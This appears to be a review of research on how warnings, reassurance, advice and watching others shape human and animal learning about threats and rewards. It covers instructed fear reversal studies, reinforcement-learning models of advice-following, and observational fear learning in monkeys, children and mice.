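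In *Potentiation of the startle reflex is in line with contingency reversal instructions*, Mertens and De Houwer (2016) tested whether startle would reverse as readily after real shocks. They told 36 students that a shock could follow four of six shapes. Shocks followed two of these four shapes on three of their six appearances, and never followed the other two. The students then read new instructions that reversed the meaning of one shape of each kind, and had to pass a memory test without a mistake before continuing. There were no shocks in the second phase.

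Startle switched immediately and completely with the instructions, whether or not real shocks had followed a shape, although Mertens and De Houwer had expected it to change less than sweating. Both the instructions and the real shocks affected expectancy ratings and skin conductance, which measures sweating. This is the opposite of what we would expect if startle reflects experience and sweating reflects knowledge.

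Differences in how certain participants were about what they had been told could account for much of this disagreement too. The students had just shown that they knew which shapes were safe, and they rated their expectation of a shock every time a shape appeared, which would have kept the new rule in mind. Sevenster and colleagues' result fits this explanation only if some of their participants doubted that the shocks had ended. An experiment that varied the credibility of the same reassurance would test this more directly than comparing results from different laboratories.

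### Traces of real shocks

A person's responses may follow an instruction while the brain retains some record of what happened before. To look for such a record, Braem, De Houwer and colleagues (2017), in *Pattern Analyses Reveal Separate Experience-Based Fear Memories in the Human Right Amygdala*, gave participants the same instructions about two kinds of cue but let them experience shocks with only one kind. They compared the pattern of activity across many small volumes of brain tissue, which can differ between cues even when average activity doesn't. In the right amygdala, but not in other regions associated with fear, the pattern differed between cues that participants had experienced with shocks and cues whose shocks they had only read about. A second experiment supported this finding.

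Besides leaving a separate memory, feeling the shocks may make a person expect the next one more strongly. A later article raises this possibility in its title, *Does US expectancy mediate the additive effects of CS-US pairings*. If stronger expectation explains the difference, the pattern in the amygdala need not be a special record of experience.

Wisniewski, Braem and colleagues (2022) reversed the instructions, which the earlier study by Braem and colleagues had not done. Their study, *Effects of experiencing CS-US pairings on instructed fear reversal*, had 40 participants and a design much like Mertens and De Houwer's. They tested whether a cue that had been paired with shocks but was now safe still resembled the cues that remained dangerous. If the shocks had a lasting effect, the now-safe cue should be more similar to a dangerous cue that had also been paired with shocks than to one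 that participants had only read about.

They expected to find such a trace only in the right amygdala. They found it in nearly every other region they examined, including the insula, the striatum and the left amygdala, while the evidence for the right amygdala was inconclusive. The trace did not weaken over the 18 minutes of the second phase. Yet participants' expectancy ratings changed with the instructions to the same extent whether or not they had felt shocks after a cue, and so did their fear ratings. (The researchers had hoped to compare sweating as well, but detected no usable responses.)

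Wisniewski and colleagues suggest that participants may have trusted the instructions less, and relied more on what they had felt, because two of the four cues they were warned about were never followed by shocks. It is also unclear what the trace represents, since similar brain patterns could reflect a memory of the shocks without any fear. A person can remember which ring of the stove burned them, for example, without fearing it now that it is broken. Taken with the results of Atlas and of Braem, the experiment makes it likely that some effect of real shocks persists after an instruction, but it gives little support to the idea that this effect is confined to the right amygdala.

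### Interfering with the amygdala

Researchers can also test whether learning depends on the amygdala without studying patients who have lost part of it. Meijer, Carpino and colleagues (2026), in *The human amygdala in threat learning and extinction*, aimed low-intensity ultrasound at both amygdalae of 25 healthy adults while they learned which pictures of snakes came with a shock. Each person learned about two pairs of pictures, one during ultrasound and the other during a sham treatment with a matching sound. In each pair, a shock followed one of the pictures half the time.

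Ultrasound slowed the learning. Around the third to fifth trials, participants' skin conductance responses differed less between the dangerous and the safe picture than under the sham treatment, but this effect later disappeared. After both the ultrasound and the shocks stopped, participants' responses to the dangerous picture faded sooner if they had learned about it during ultrasound. Ultrasound aimed at the hippocampus in another 25 people did not slow learning in this way. Meijer and colleagues conclude that the amygdala helps people to learn about threats quickly and forget them slowly.

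These results also complicate the view that sweating reflects only what a person knows. In this experiment, early changes in sweating depended partly on the amygdala. In Atlas and colleagues' experiment, sweating switched with the instructions while the amygdala continued to respond according to past shocks. Both findings can be true if the brain has more than one route to sweating. Atlas and colleagues suggest that conscious expectation can cause sweating through pathways that bypass the amygdala. They mention patients with part of one temporal lobe removed who still sweated more at a dangerous cue while also rating how much they expected a shock.

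Meijer and colleagues told participants to find out which snakes came with a shock and gave them no other information about the link, so the experiment tested direct threat learning. For instructed threat learning, the closest causal evidence is still from Funayama and colleagues, who found that a warning did not strengthen startle in patients with surgery on the left temporal lobe. But that warning did not contradict anything the patients had experienced. Applying ultrasound while people read a warning, and again while they read that the warning no longer holds, would show whether the amygdala is needed for either.

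### Reassurance is harder than warning

In Stemerding and colleagues' three experiments, reassurance left startle unchanged in two, but news of renewed danger raised it in all three. Participants startled more as soon as they read that strong shocks were returning, or once the experimenter had reattached the electrodes. Their skin conductance also rose. In the second and third experiments, participants received no shocks during the last phase, so a new shock could not have caused the rise.

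The renewed fear was also less specific to the dangerous cue. After the experimenter reattached the electrodes, startle rose as much for the safe cue as for the dangerous one, and in the third experiment sweating did too. Participants in that experiment later rated how much they had expected a shock at that point. On a scale from 0 to 10, they gave the dangerous cue 6.8 and the safe cue 5.1, although no shock had ever followed the safe cue.

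Words can even cancel the effect of safe experience. Mertens and colleagues describe a 2011 experiment by Raes and others in which participants learned that a loud noise followed a coloured square, then saw the square repeatedly without the noise. The experimenters then interrupted the session, blaming a technical fault that they said they had now fixed. They told half the participants that the fault had also stopped the noises. Those participants immediately expected the noise again and sweated more at the square, because the quiet trials no longer meant that it was safe.

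Imagination may help keep a fear going. In studies by Davey and co-workers, participants who repeatedly pictured the unpleasant outcome after learning continued to sweat more at the cue than people who had pictured something else.

Reassurance often works well too. In most of the instructed extinction studies that Mertens and colleagues review, telling participants that the shocks were over removed the fear immediately and completely. The instruction tended to work less well when the shock was intense, when the cues were snakes or spiders, or when the researchers measured how much participants liked the cue. McNally (1981), however, reversed people's skin conductance responses to snakes and spiders with a simple instruction.

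Words seem to change expectations more easily than dislikes. In a study by Boddez and colleagues (2017), participants learned that a shock followed a black or white square, then read that the more an image resembled that square, the less likely a shock was. Their expectations changed to match, but they still disliked the images most similar to the original square. Luck and Lipp found that reversal instructions could change how much people liked a cue, but Mertens and colleagues describe this effect as weaker than those on other measures. So the girl might be sure that the left ring is cold and still dislike the look of it.

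A warning alone can create a fear that is hard to remove fully. In *Fear expression and return of fear following threat instruction*, Mertens, Kuhn and colleagues (2016) found that a warning produced immediate fear that later information about safety in the situation could not completely remove. This was true of every measure they used, including startle. Fear also returned to a similar degree after a reminder whether or not participants had experienced shocks with the cue.

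Danger might be easier to teach than safety because ignoring a true warning can hurt a person far more than heeding a false one, so it makes sense to become wary at a small chance of harm. It also takes more to reassure people than to warn them, because a reassurance has to rule out harm rather than just show that it is possible. A listener who is 90% convinced by a reassurance may still have reason to be afraid.

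The experiments do not yet prove that words create a new fear more effectively than they remove an old one. Stemerding and colleagues always gave the reassurance first and the bad news second, by which time participants may have trusted such announcements more. Atlas and colleagues' model cannot test for the asymmetry, because its single ρ for both cues makes the two effects equally strong. Mertens and De Houwer found complete reversal in both directions. A fairer test would give equally believable news of danger and safety, and vary which came first.

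## Advice about rewards and its effect on choice

In most of the experiments on warnings, participants could only wait for the shock. But much of the advice people receive is about what to choose, and they can check it against the results of following it. Suppose a friend tells a woman that the left of two slot machines pays out more often. She plays it and loses. That loss is weak evidence against the advice, because even a good machine often pays nothing. If she keeps playing, she can judge the machine by her own wins and losses as well as her friend's advice.

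### Where advice could act

Researchers have proposed several accounts of how people combine advice with their own experience, each a small change to the Rescorla–Wagner rule. In these accounts, the outcome is a payoff, and the learner keeps an expected value for each option and usually picks the one with the higher value.

In the simplest account, advice changes only the starting value:

starting value of the advised option = usual starting value + head start

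After that, she learns from payoffs as if nobody had advised her. Similarly, in the model that Atlas and colleagues used, ordinary learning resumes after each reversal.

Biele, Rieskamp and colleagues (2011), in *The Neural Basis of Following Advice*, argue for an account in which advice adds a bonus to every payoff from the advised option:

new value = old value + learning rate × (payoff + bonus − old value)

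The bonus makes a win count for more than it is worth and a loss count for less. A loss smaller than the bonus can even count as a gain.

Doll, Hutchison and Frank (2011), in *Dopaminergic genes predict individual differences in susceptibility to confirmation bias*, favour an account in which advice changes how much people learn from each payoff. Tardiff, Graves and Thompson-Schill (2018), in *The Role of Frontostriatal Systems in Instructed Reinforcement Learning*, give it as a pair of rules for the advised option:

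after a win: new value = old value + (learning rate × boost) × prediction error

after a loss: new value = old value + (learning rate ÷ damping) × prediction error

The boost and the damping are both at least 1, so results that agree with the advice have more effect than results that contradict it.

Suppose the friend is wrong. The advised machine pays 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing, while the other pays 1 with probability 0.6. The learning rate is 0.1, and without advice the woman would start with an estimate of 0.5 for each machine. The head start and the bonus are both 0.3, and the boost and the damping are both 2. The table shows her average estimate for the advised machine if she keeps playing it.

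| Account | At the start | After 20 plays | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Starting value | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Outcome bonus | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Confirmation bias | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

Each play removes a tenth of the remaining head start, so after 20 plays it has shrunk from 0.3 to about 0.04 (0.3 × 0.9²⁰). By the 14th play, her average estimate for the machine she has been playing has fallen below 0.5, which is still her estimate for the machine she hasn't tried.

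With the bonus, her estimate for the worse machine settles at 0.7, above the 0.6 that the better machine pays, so she could play both for years and still prefer the worse one. Confirmation bias has the same effect for a different reason. Her learning rate is four times as high after a win as after a loss, and the estimate settles where the upward and downward steps balance.

The better machine would have the higher estimate if the bonus were below 0.2, the real difference between the machines, or if the boost and the damping were both below 1.5. The two accounts also differ on a machine that never pays. The confirmation-biased estimate would fall to zero because there would be no wins to magnify, while the bonus would keep the estimate at 0.3.

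### Testing the accounts

Biele and colleagues compared several such models using a card game. In a brain scanner, 21 people made 168 choices among four decks. Two identical decks were good, and the other two, also identical, were poor, with slightly larger gains but much larger losses. Before the game, each participant received a form on which an earlier player had marked one deck as the best choice. Participants had reason to trust this advice because they knew the adviser's pay depended partly on their earnings, but five of them received wrong advice.

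Each deck had a twin with identical payoffs, so the payoffs could not explain a preference for the recommended deck. Participants chose the recommended deck 41.5% of the time and its twin 21.5% of the time, and they preferred it throughout the game. If the advice had given the deck only an initial advantage, that preference should have faded. Participants also learned from the payoffs, since those given bad advice chose the good decks more often in the second half than in the first.

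Given these choices, the bonus model was about 40 times more likely than a model that ignored the advice, and a model with both a bonus and a head start was about 30 times more likely. The combined model did best on a second measure that penalises extra parameters less. Removing its bonus worsened the fit more than removing its head start. This is good evidence that the effect of advice can last, but a bonus and a confirmation bias can lead to much the same choices.

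Doll and colleagues tested people who had received possibly wrong information about rewards. Participants relied on it too much and learned too little about the real payoffs, and confirmation bias best described their choices. Tardiff and colleagues then used a similar task and reached a different conclusion. Their participants saw three pairs of Japanese characters and learned which character in each pair paid off more often. When one of the characters (D) first appeared, participants read on the screen that it had the best chance of being correct, but its partner (C) actually paid off more often.

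The analysis included 103 people, who saw each pair 80 times during training. A typical participant chose C over D only about 43% of the time, but chose the better character about 66% of the time in another pair (E and F) with the same chances of reward. Participants chose C more often as training went on. In a final test without feedback, the odds were almost five to one that they would choose D over F, although the two had been rewarded equally often.

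Tardiff and colleagues found that the best fit was a fourth account, in which people learn the payoffs normally but favour the advised option unless the alternative seems better by more than some margin. The woman at the slot machines would correctly estimate that the left machine pays 0.4 and the right one 0.6. If her margin were 0.3, she would still tend to play the left.

What we say she has learned depends on whether the advice changed what she expects or only what she chooses. In the bonus and confirmation-bias accounts, she overestimates how much the advised machine pays. In the fourth account, she knows that it pays less and plays it anyway, perhaps from loyalty to her friend. Choices alone don't distinguish these accounts well, because a person who overestimates an option can behave almost identically to one who will leave it only if another seems better by some margin. Researchers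 could ask participants how often they think each option pays, or let them bet on its next payoff.

*Disentangling the contribution of individual and social learning processes in human advice-taking behavior* (2024) suggests that someone might follow advice without expecting a better payoff because they value compliance with advice in general. It distinguishes this from trusting an adviser who has been helpful before. Valuing compliance could come from a social norm such as respect or reciprocity, or from an assumption that teachers know what they are talking about.

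### What advice does to reward signals

Measuring brain activity is another way to test whether advice changes how people process payoffs. Li, Delgado and Phelps (2011) compared people learning from feedback with people who had been told how likely each cue was to bring a reward. The instructed people chose better. Payoffs also produced weaker learning signals in their nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, and in their ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes. This weakening was related to activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which helps people keep rules in mind. Tardiff and colleagues interpret such results as a sign that the prefrontal cortex influences learning in the striatum.

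A weaker response to payoffs makes sense if someone already knows the exact probabilities, because they learn nothing from another win or loss. *Adaptive behaviour and feedback processing integrate experience and instruction in reinforcement learning* (2017) makes this point and also describes a task in which participants needed the instructions to interpret the feedback. In that task, instructions strengthened the brain's processing of prediction errors.

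Biele and colleagues found that after participants followed advice, responses to gains and losses differed less than usual in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the lower striatum. But in the septal area, a small region deep in the middle of the brain, and in the left caudate, another part of the striatum, gains produced a larger response and losses a smaller drop than when participants had ignored the advice. Biele and colleagues conclude that following advice is rewarding in itself.

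This supports the idea that advice changes how people evaluate a payoff, and is harder to explain by a bias that acts only at the moment of choice. But participants chose when to follow the advice, so the trials on which they followed it may have differed in other ways. Biele and colleagues recommend randomly mixing tasks with and without advice.

Tardiff and colleagues tried to influence the prefrontal cortex by passing a weak current through electrodes on the scalp during training. They expected one direction of current to make people stick more closely to the false advice. Participants given a sham treatment chose C more often in the second quarter of training than in the first, while those given this current hardly changed. The difference appeared only early in training, so the result is modest evidence that the prefrontal cortex helps maintain the bias.

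The genetic evidence is weaker. Doll and colleagues reported that a variant of the COMT gene, which affects dopamine in the prefrontal cortex, predicted how long people kept following wrong instructions. Tardiff and colleagues found stronger bias during training only in the 15 participants with two copies of the variant. When they grouped participants as Doll and colleagues had done, the difference disappeared.

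### When a learned threat guides a choice

Advice about rewards usually leads people to try an option, so they soon receive evidence about it, whereas a threat leads them to avoid the option. In *Social threat learning transfers to decision making in humans*, Lindström, Golkar and colleagues (2019) tested whether a threat learned from others would affect later choices that could bring real shocks. Across three experiments, 120 participants first learned about threatening cues by receiving shocks themselves, watching someone else or being told. They then had to make choices and learn from the results.

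Both observed and instructed threats strongly affected these choices, and Lindström and colleagues describe the influence as surprisingly inflexible. It could help or harm, depending on whether what people had seen or heard was accurate, according to a statement from the paper reprinted by MindBlog (2019). Different models best described the influence of watching and of instruction. This could reflect different brain systems, but the study did not measure brain activity, as Karolinska Institutet (2019) noted when it announced the findings.

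In a later experiment, Selbing, Sandberg and colleagues (2024), in *The Transfer of Social Threat Learning to Decision Making Is Robust to Extinction*, measured how much an outdated threat can mislead people. The 230 participants first learned about two cues from someone else, then chose between options 35 times and received shocks after some choices. What they had learned still held in one condition but no longer held in the other. The odds of choosing the better option were about a third as high when it no longer held. Going by their figures, a typical participant midway through this phase made the better choice about 74% of the time, compared with 90% when it still held.

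Before choosing, some participants went through social or direct extinction, while others waited. Extinction did not measurably change the bias, so evidence that a cue has become safe may not change what people choose.

People are more flexible when they can judge an adviser repeatedly. In *Integration of social cues and individual experiences during instrumental avoidance learning* (Pärnamets and Olsson, 2020), a face glanced towards one of two options before each choice. Some faces gave reliable clues about which option was more likely to bring a shock, and others glanced at random. Participants met each face in three blocks of 12 choices, with new options each time.

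On the first choice of the third block, participants knew nothing about the new options. They chose the safer one 84% of the time when a reliable face looked afraid, 70% when a reliable face looked neutral, and 54% when the face was unreliable, so they had remembered which faces to trust. In the model that fitted best, people learned separately about the options and the faces, and a fearful expression added a fixed bonus to the advised option. Most participants still gave more weight to their own experience than to the faces.

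### When new instructions reverse the choice

Lindström and colleagues' participants had to learn from shocks whether their first information was wrong. In *Pavlovian to instrumental transfer of control over fight or flight decisions*, Eder and Mitschke (2025) tested what happens when people are instead told that the right response has changed.

In the computer game, participants learned to attack one monster and flee from another. They then learned which landscape each monster appeared in, without having to respond. In the final phase, they saw only the landscapes and had to choose whether to attack or flee from the hidden monster. Since they had never practised either response in a landscape, they had to combine what they knew about the landscapes and the monsters.

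Before this phase, one group read that the monsters had adapted and that the opposite defence would now work. The table shows how often each group chose to fight in the second experiment, which had 76 participants.

| Landscape | Standard instructions | Reversed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Home of the monster they had learned to attack | 61% | 28% |
| Home of the monster they had learned to flee | 43% | 60% |

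The instructions reversed the landscapes' influence on choice without any new practice. This happened again in a third experiment with 83 people, even when participants expected especially dangerous monsters. The effect of a learned cue on choice can therefore depend on what the person believes the cue means, as model-based learning would predict.

Following the reversed instructions may take more effort than following the original training. Eder and Mitschke describe an experiment by Seabrooke and colleagues in which people worked for beer or chocolate and then received similar reversed instructions. The instructions changed people's choices only if they weren't also doing a demanding memory task. Eder and Mitschke had included a memory task too, but they ran their experiment online and couldn't confirm that the task had made the game harder.

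The monster game doesn't show that people can easily drop a real fear when told to, because nobody in it risked pain and participants had trained until they knew all the connections perfectly. The instruction also told them exactly what to do, whereas participants in Lindström and colleagues' task had to work out from uncertain results whether anything was wrong. Giving some of those participants a clear correction before they chose would show how much of the inflexibility comes from having to discover the error.

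### How long to trust advice

Following advice despite a few bad results can be reasonable. Suppose the woman knows that her friend is right about slot machines 80% of the time. The left machine pays with probability 0.6 if the friend is right and 0.4 if the friend is wrong. The odds that the advice is right start at 4 to 1. Each loss multiplies them by two thirds (0.4 ÷ 0.6), and each win multiplies them by one and a half.

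After three losses in a row, the odds are still about 1.2 to 1 in the friend's favour, so it makes sense to keep playing. A fourth loss brings them below even. If the machine really pays only 40% of the time, it takes 20 plays on average for losses to outnumber wins by four. If the friend is right 95% of the time, losses must outnumber wins by eight, which takes 40 plays on average. So someone who follows bad advice for 20 plays may be reasoning correctly.

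But after 100 plays with 40 wins and 60 losses, the odds are more than 800 to 1 that the friend is wrong. A woman who still prefers the left machine has let the advice outweigh much better evidence, unless she has a reason other than money to play it. A Brown University article (2011) about Doll and colleagues' study uses a similar example and calls it foolish to believe for too long that a slot machine pays off.

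A lasting bonus can still be useful if most advice is good. Even people who have correctly learned which option is better don't choose it every time, especially when the difference is small. If the advised machine really pays 0.6 and the other 0.4, a bonus of 0.3 makes the gap seem like 0.5 instead of 0.2. The learner will then choose the better machine more consistently and win more, even though her estimates are less accurate.

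Biele and colleagues confirmed this advantage in computer simulations of 100 choices. When good and bad advice were equally likely, the bonus model still earned more than the starting-value model in most conditions. It earned less only when the options were hard to tell apart and the bonus was large enough to make a bad option seem better than a good one. The starting-value model lost more after bad advice because it avoided the better options until it had unlearned what it first expected. But Biele and colleagues scaled the head start by the number of trials, so a strong one could take a long time to unlearn. A smaller head start, like the one in the slot-machine example, would reduce earnings less.

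The risk of checking advice also matters. The Brown University article contrasts the slot machine with a high-voltage warning sign, which nobody should test by experience. People who believe a false recommendation tend to discover the error because they keep trying the option and seeing the results, but someone who believes a false warning may never try the option, and so has no experience of her own that contradicts it.

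## Learning a threat by watching others

A person can learn about something without the risk by watching someone else try it. Suppose the girl's little brother puts his palm on the hot stove and screams. If she keeps away from the stove the next morning, when he isn't in the kitchen, she has learned about it from what happened to him.

This is observational threat learning, with her brother as the demonstrator. At the same moment, the girl may also catch her brother's fear, so that her heart pounds while he screams and slows once he stops. She may also copy him and pull back her own hand. She could do either without learning anything about the stove, so researchers test observers later, with the cue present and the demonstrator gone.

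In experiments with rhesus monkeys, Mineka and Cook separated catching another monkey's fear from learning to fear a snake. Each observer watched another monkey react fearfully to a snake, but only some observers could see the snake. All of them became distressed in the first session, but in later sessions only those who could see the snake did. Another monkey's fear was therefore upsetting by itself, but observers soon got used to it. In a further experiment, one session was enough to make observers afraid of snakes, so the lasting distress may have been their own fear of the snake.

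### Distress in place of a shock

The usual explanation is that the demonstrator's distress takes the place of the painful outcome. The brother's scream upsets the girl, and she connects it with the stove. The Rescorla–Wagner rule can handle this case unchanged if the outcome is how bad the scream is for her. If her own burn would count as −1 and her brother's scream counts as −0.4, then with a learning rate of 0.3, one such scene lowers the stove's value from 0 to −0.12, and many would bring it close to −0.4.

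If this is right, stronger distress should produce more learning. Mineka and Cook found that the more fear the first monkey showed, the more distressed the observer became while watching. Earlier experiments from the same laboratory linked how much fear the first monkey showed to how much observers later feared snakes.

But the girl could also learn from the scream without being upset by it. She could conclude that stoves burn, just as she would from her father's warning, and work out what would happen if she touched one. She would only need to understand what she sees, whereas the first account requires her to feel something while she watches. In most scenes both will happen together, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributes.

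### Monkeys, toy snakes and flowers

If seeing another's distress works like a shock, it might make an observer afraid of anything. This is hard to test in monkeys because they don't panic at harmless things, and a weaker display of fear would make the comparison unfair. Cook and Mineka (1989), in *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, solved this problem by editing videotapes. They filmed two monkeys reacting to a live snake and a very large toy snake. Then they replaced the snake in the picture with smaller toy snakes in one version and artificial flowers in another, so the frightened monkey's movements were identical in both.

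The observers were 22 laboratory-raised monkeys that had never encountered a snake or a flower. Each saw one version in 12 sessions over three to four weeks. Before and after these sessions, the experimenters put a treat behind an open box containing a toy snake or flowers, so the monkey had to reach over the object to get the food. They timed the reach, up to 60 seconds, and counted signs of disturbance such as grimacing or retreating to the back of the cage.

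At first both groups reached quickly. After the tapes, the monkeys that saw the snake version hesitated over the toy snakes and were more disturbed by them. Those that saw the flower version reached over the flowers as readily as before.

A second experiment, with 20 monkeys, used a toy crocodile and a toy rabbit. Each tape showed both objects, and the filmed monkey seemed to fear one and reached calmly over the other. Observers who saw it fear the crocodile came to fear the crocodile but not the rabbit, while those who saw it fear the rabbit came to fear neither. The second group had also seen a panicking monkey and a crocodile, so general alarm can't explain why the first group feared the crocodile.

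Copying doesn't explain the results either. On every tape the frightened monkey refused to reach for its food, so an observer that only copied it would have refused to reach over flowers too. The observers also couldn't have been trying to produce the result the experimenter wanted, since monkeys don't know what that is.

In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, monkeys learned to connect videotaped flowers and toy snakes with a reward at fairly similar rates. So their failure to learn to fear flowers wasn't just because flowers were hard to notice or remember. Cook and Mineka think natural selection is the likely reason, because these monkeys had no experience with any of the objects.

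They acknowledge gaps in this argument. There is little direct evidence that snakes preyed on rhesus monkeys, and even less that crocodiles did. Monkeys raised in the wild feared the toy crocodile, but perhaps only because it looks somewhat like a snake. It is also unclear what the observers recognised, since a rubber snake doesn't slither or smell like a real one. The groups were small, so the experiments could have missed a mild fear of flowers. Still, the results make it hard to believe that a display of terror teaches observers to fear any object equally well. What they learn depends partly on what they are already disposed to fear.

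### Children and scared faces

Children do not show the same limit so clearly. Askew and Field showed children pictures of unfamiliar animals beside photographs of scared faces. The children became more afraid of these animals, and the change lasted at least a week. They were also more cautious about approaching a box they believed held one of the animals. Three months later, an indirect test that didn't ask about fear still detected negative attitudes.

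Askew, Dunne and colleagues (2013), in *Stimulus fear-relevance and the vicarious learning pathway to childhood fears*, then varied what appeared with the faces. In three experiments, children aged 6 to 11 saw things such as flowers, caterpillars and snakes. They became more afraid of whatever they had seen with a scared face, by about the same amount whether or not people commonly fear it. Dubi and colleagues (2008) found a similar pattern in toddlers, who became wary of toys after seeing their mothers react badly to them.

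The children's results don't necessarily contradict the monkeys'. Cook and Mineka measured strong fear of an object within reach, while Askew and colleagues relied largely on what children said about pictures. Children may also assume that an adult who looks frightened has a reason to be, and so accept that even a flower could be dangerous. Parents' verbal warnings, by contrast, had worked for snakes and spiders but not for lizards and turtles. But these studies differ in too many ways to show that faces can teach children to fear more things than words can.

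Another experiment compared ways of protecting children aged 7 to 10 from learning to fear an animal by seeing other people's scared faces. Beforehand, some children saw other people respond positively to the animal, and some became familiar with it by observation. Both reduced the fear they learned later, but reassuring written information did not. Children may pay less attention to a text than to a face, but the result also fits the possibility that watching changes something that words don't easily change.

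### The amygdala while watching

The same brain areas might be active when a person feels a shock and when she sees someone else get one. In *Learning fears by observing others*, Olsson, Nearing and Phelps (2007) scanned people who watched a video of another person receiving shocks and knew they would face the same treatment. Afterwards the observers were put in a similar situation. According to Live Science's *Brain Can Learn Fear By Seeing Others’ Fears*, the amygdala responded both during the video and when participants saw the blue squares that had come with the shocks.

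The observers had no personal experience of the shocks, so this was closer to the no-outcome case than most experiments on warnings. Their second response, when they saw the squares themselves, is better evidence of learning than their activity during the video, which might only be a reaction to another person's pain. That person was no longer there when the observers saw the squares. However, the observers had also been warned that their turn was coming, so they could have been afraid for themselves while they watched. It is difficult to say how much of their later fear came from the video and how much came from the warning.

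*A common neural network differentially mediates direct and social fear learning* (Lindström, Haaker and Olsson, 2018) compared learning a threat by watching others with learning it from direct experience. It found no detectable difference in people's behaviour, and both kinds of learning involved the amygdala, the anterior insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, a strip on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. In its model, information entered this network through the amygdala when people received shocks themselves and through the anterior insula when they watched someone else receive them.

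Kredlow and colleagues report that brain scans show a response in the amygdala, the insula and the upper part of the anterior cingulate cortex both when people are told about a threat and when they learn about it by watching others. We therefore can't tell from the active regions alone whether watching is more like being told or more like being shocked.

### Faces hidden by a mask

Olsson and Phelps (2004) looked for a difference by comparing all three kinds of learning in one experiment. The cues were photographs of angry faces. One group received mild shocks with one of the faces. A second group watched someone else show distress while receiving shocks with that face. A third group was only told that a shock would follow it.

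All three groups then saw the faces under two conditions. In one, they saw each face clearly. In the other, each face appeared very briefly, then a second image, the mask, immediately replaced it, which usually keeps people from noticing the face. Olsson and Phelps measured whether participants sweated more at the threatening face than at the safe one.

| How participants learned | Clearly visible faces | Masked faces |
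|---|---|---|
| By receiving shocks | More sweating at the threatening face | More sweating at the threatening face |
| By watching someone receive shocks | More sweating at the threatening face | More sweating at the threatening face |
| By being told | More sweating at the threatening face | No reliable difference |

The three groups responded to the visible faces to about the same extent. With the masked faces, the observers still responded like the people who had felt the shocks, but the people who had only been told about them did not. One explanation is that someone who has only been told can't apply the rule to a face she hasn't consciously seen. An observer saw something upsetting while the face was on the screen, and may have formed a more direct link between the two. This fits the account in which distress takes the place of the shock.

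The lack of a reliable response to masked faces in the instructed group does not by itself show that this group differed from the others. Showing that requires a direct comparison between groups large enough to reveal a difference between small responses. If instruction produced a response half as strong as watching did, a modest sample could easily miss the weaker response and detect the stronger one.

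Masks also hide faces less reliably than they seem to. *Sentio ergo est*, a review of research on unseen emotional stimuli, describes an experiment in which people saw masked faces for 33 milliseconds and had to say whether each one was fearful. Their percentage of correct answers was no better than chance. But people who are unsure may answer "no" nearly every time, which hides whatever they did see. On a measure that corrects for such habits, they performed above chance. If some participants in Olsson and Phelps's experiment glimpsed the masked faces, the observers' response was not unconscious, although that wouldn't explain why the instructed group didn't respond.

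Later studies of masked cues have had mixed results. In *Fear Conditioning to Subliminal Fear Relevant and Non Fear Relevant Stimuli*, people learned directly about pictures of snakes or wallabies. They sweated more at the threatening pictures, and masking the pictures made no measurable difference. In *Early Responses to Nonconscious Fear‐Conditioned Faces*, by Bruchmann, Gespers and colleagues (2026), 40 participants read which faces would come with a loud scream and then heard the screams. The researchers later showed the faces for 17 milliseconds and recorded an electrical brain response that occurs about 170 milliseconds after a face appears. This response was larger for the threatening faces when participants saw them, but not on trials when they reported seeing only the mask.

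The two experiments measured different things, and a face might make someone sweat without changing this early response in the visual part of the brain. Bruchmann and colleagues add that effects of masked threats tend to shrink or disappear when researchers check more carefully what participants saw. The contrast between watching and telling therefore needs a larger experiment, with all three groups and a strict test of what participants could see.

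### From the cingulate cortex to the amygdala

In mice, researchers can record from individual cells and switch them off while one animal watches another. Jeon and colleagues (2010) let mice watch a neighbour receive repeated foot shocks. The observers froze, as mice typically do in response to danger. While they watched, activity in the anterior cingulate cortex became synchronised with activity in the amygdala. The review *Social learning in humans and other animals* cites the experiment as evidence that disrupting the anterior cingulate cortex impairs this kind of learning.

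Allsop and colleagues (2018) traced the connection more precisely. A cue came before each of the neighbour's shocks, so the observer could learn what it predicted. They recorded from cells in the anterior cingulate cortex, and those that send signals to the basolateral amygdala, which receives much of the amygdala's input, were especially likely to respond to the cue.

The researchers then silenced this connection while the observers watched. The observers learned less about the cue, and cells in the amygdala responded to it differently. When the connection was silenced only at the later test, mice that had already learned still showed their fear. The connection therefore helps a mouse learn from its neighbour but isn't needed to express what it has learned. This is much stronger evidence than a scan can give. But the mice may have learned less because silencing the connection made the neighbour's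 pain less upsetting.

An observer's own past also matters. Sanders and colleagues (2013) gave some mice a foot shock a day before they watched another mouse receive one. These mice froze more than observers that had never been shocked. A stressful swim didn't have the same effect, so an unpleasant experience alone wasn't enough.

One natural explanation is that a mouse responds more strongly to a pain it has felt itself. A simpler one is that a mouse that squeaks when shocked hears its own squeak as it feels the pain, so the sound may become a cue for pain. Another mouse's squeak would then frighten it through ordinary direct learning. In either case, part of what looks like learning from others would depend on the observer's own experience. But that can't be true of all of it, because the mice in Jeon and colleagues' experiment froze without having been shocked first.

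This comparison would be hard to repeat in people, because adult volunteers have already felt pain and heard themselves cry.

### Empathy, opioids and awareness

If people learn by watching because they feel distress themselves, then increasing or reducing that distress should change how much they learn. *Vicarious Fear Learning Depends on Empathic Appraisals and Trait Empathy* (2016) tested this by asking one group to feel more empathy for a demonstrator receiving shocks and another to feel less, while a third group received no instruction about empathy. In a later test, the group asked to feel more empathy showed the strongest learning. But they might also have watched more closely, which would have helped them learn even if their feelings made no difference.

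Using a drug avoids some of this difficulty, because participants don't have to follow a request. The body's own opioids dampen pain. In *Endogenous opioids regulate social threat learning in humans*, Haaker, Yi and colleagues (2017) gave people a drug that blocks opioid receptors and had them watch a demonstrator receive shocks. The drug made several brain areas respond more strongly to the demonstrator's distress, including the amygdala and the periaqueductal grey, a brainstem region involved in pain. It also made the fear that participants learned more persistent. Responses in the periaqueductal grey predicted how strongly people later responded to the cue, much as they do when people feel the pain themselves. This is the best human evidence that the demonstrator's distress can act as a kind of outcome for the observer.

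Closeness to the demonstrator seems to matter less than one might expect. In a thesis, Szczepanik (2022) compared people who watched a friend with people who watched a stranger, expecting a friend to arouse more empathy, but found no difference between the groups. Almost anyone's pain may be upsetting enough in a short experiment.

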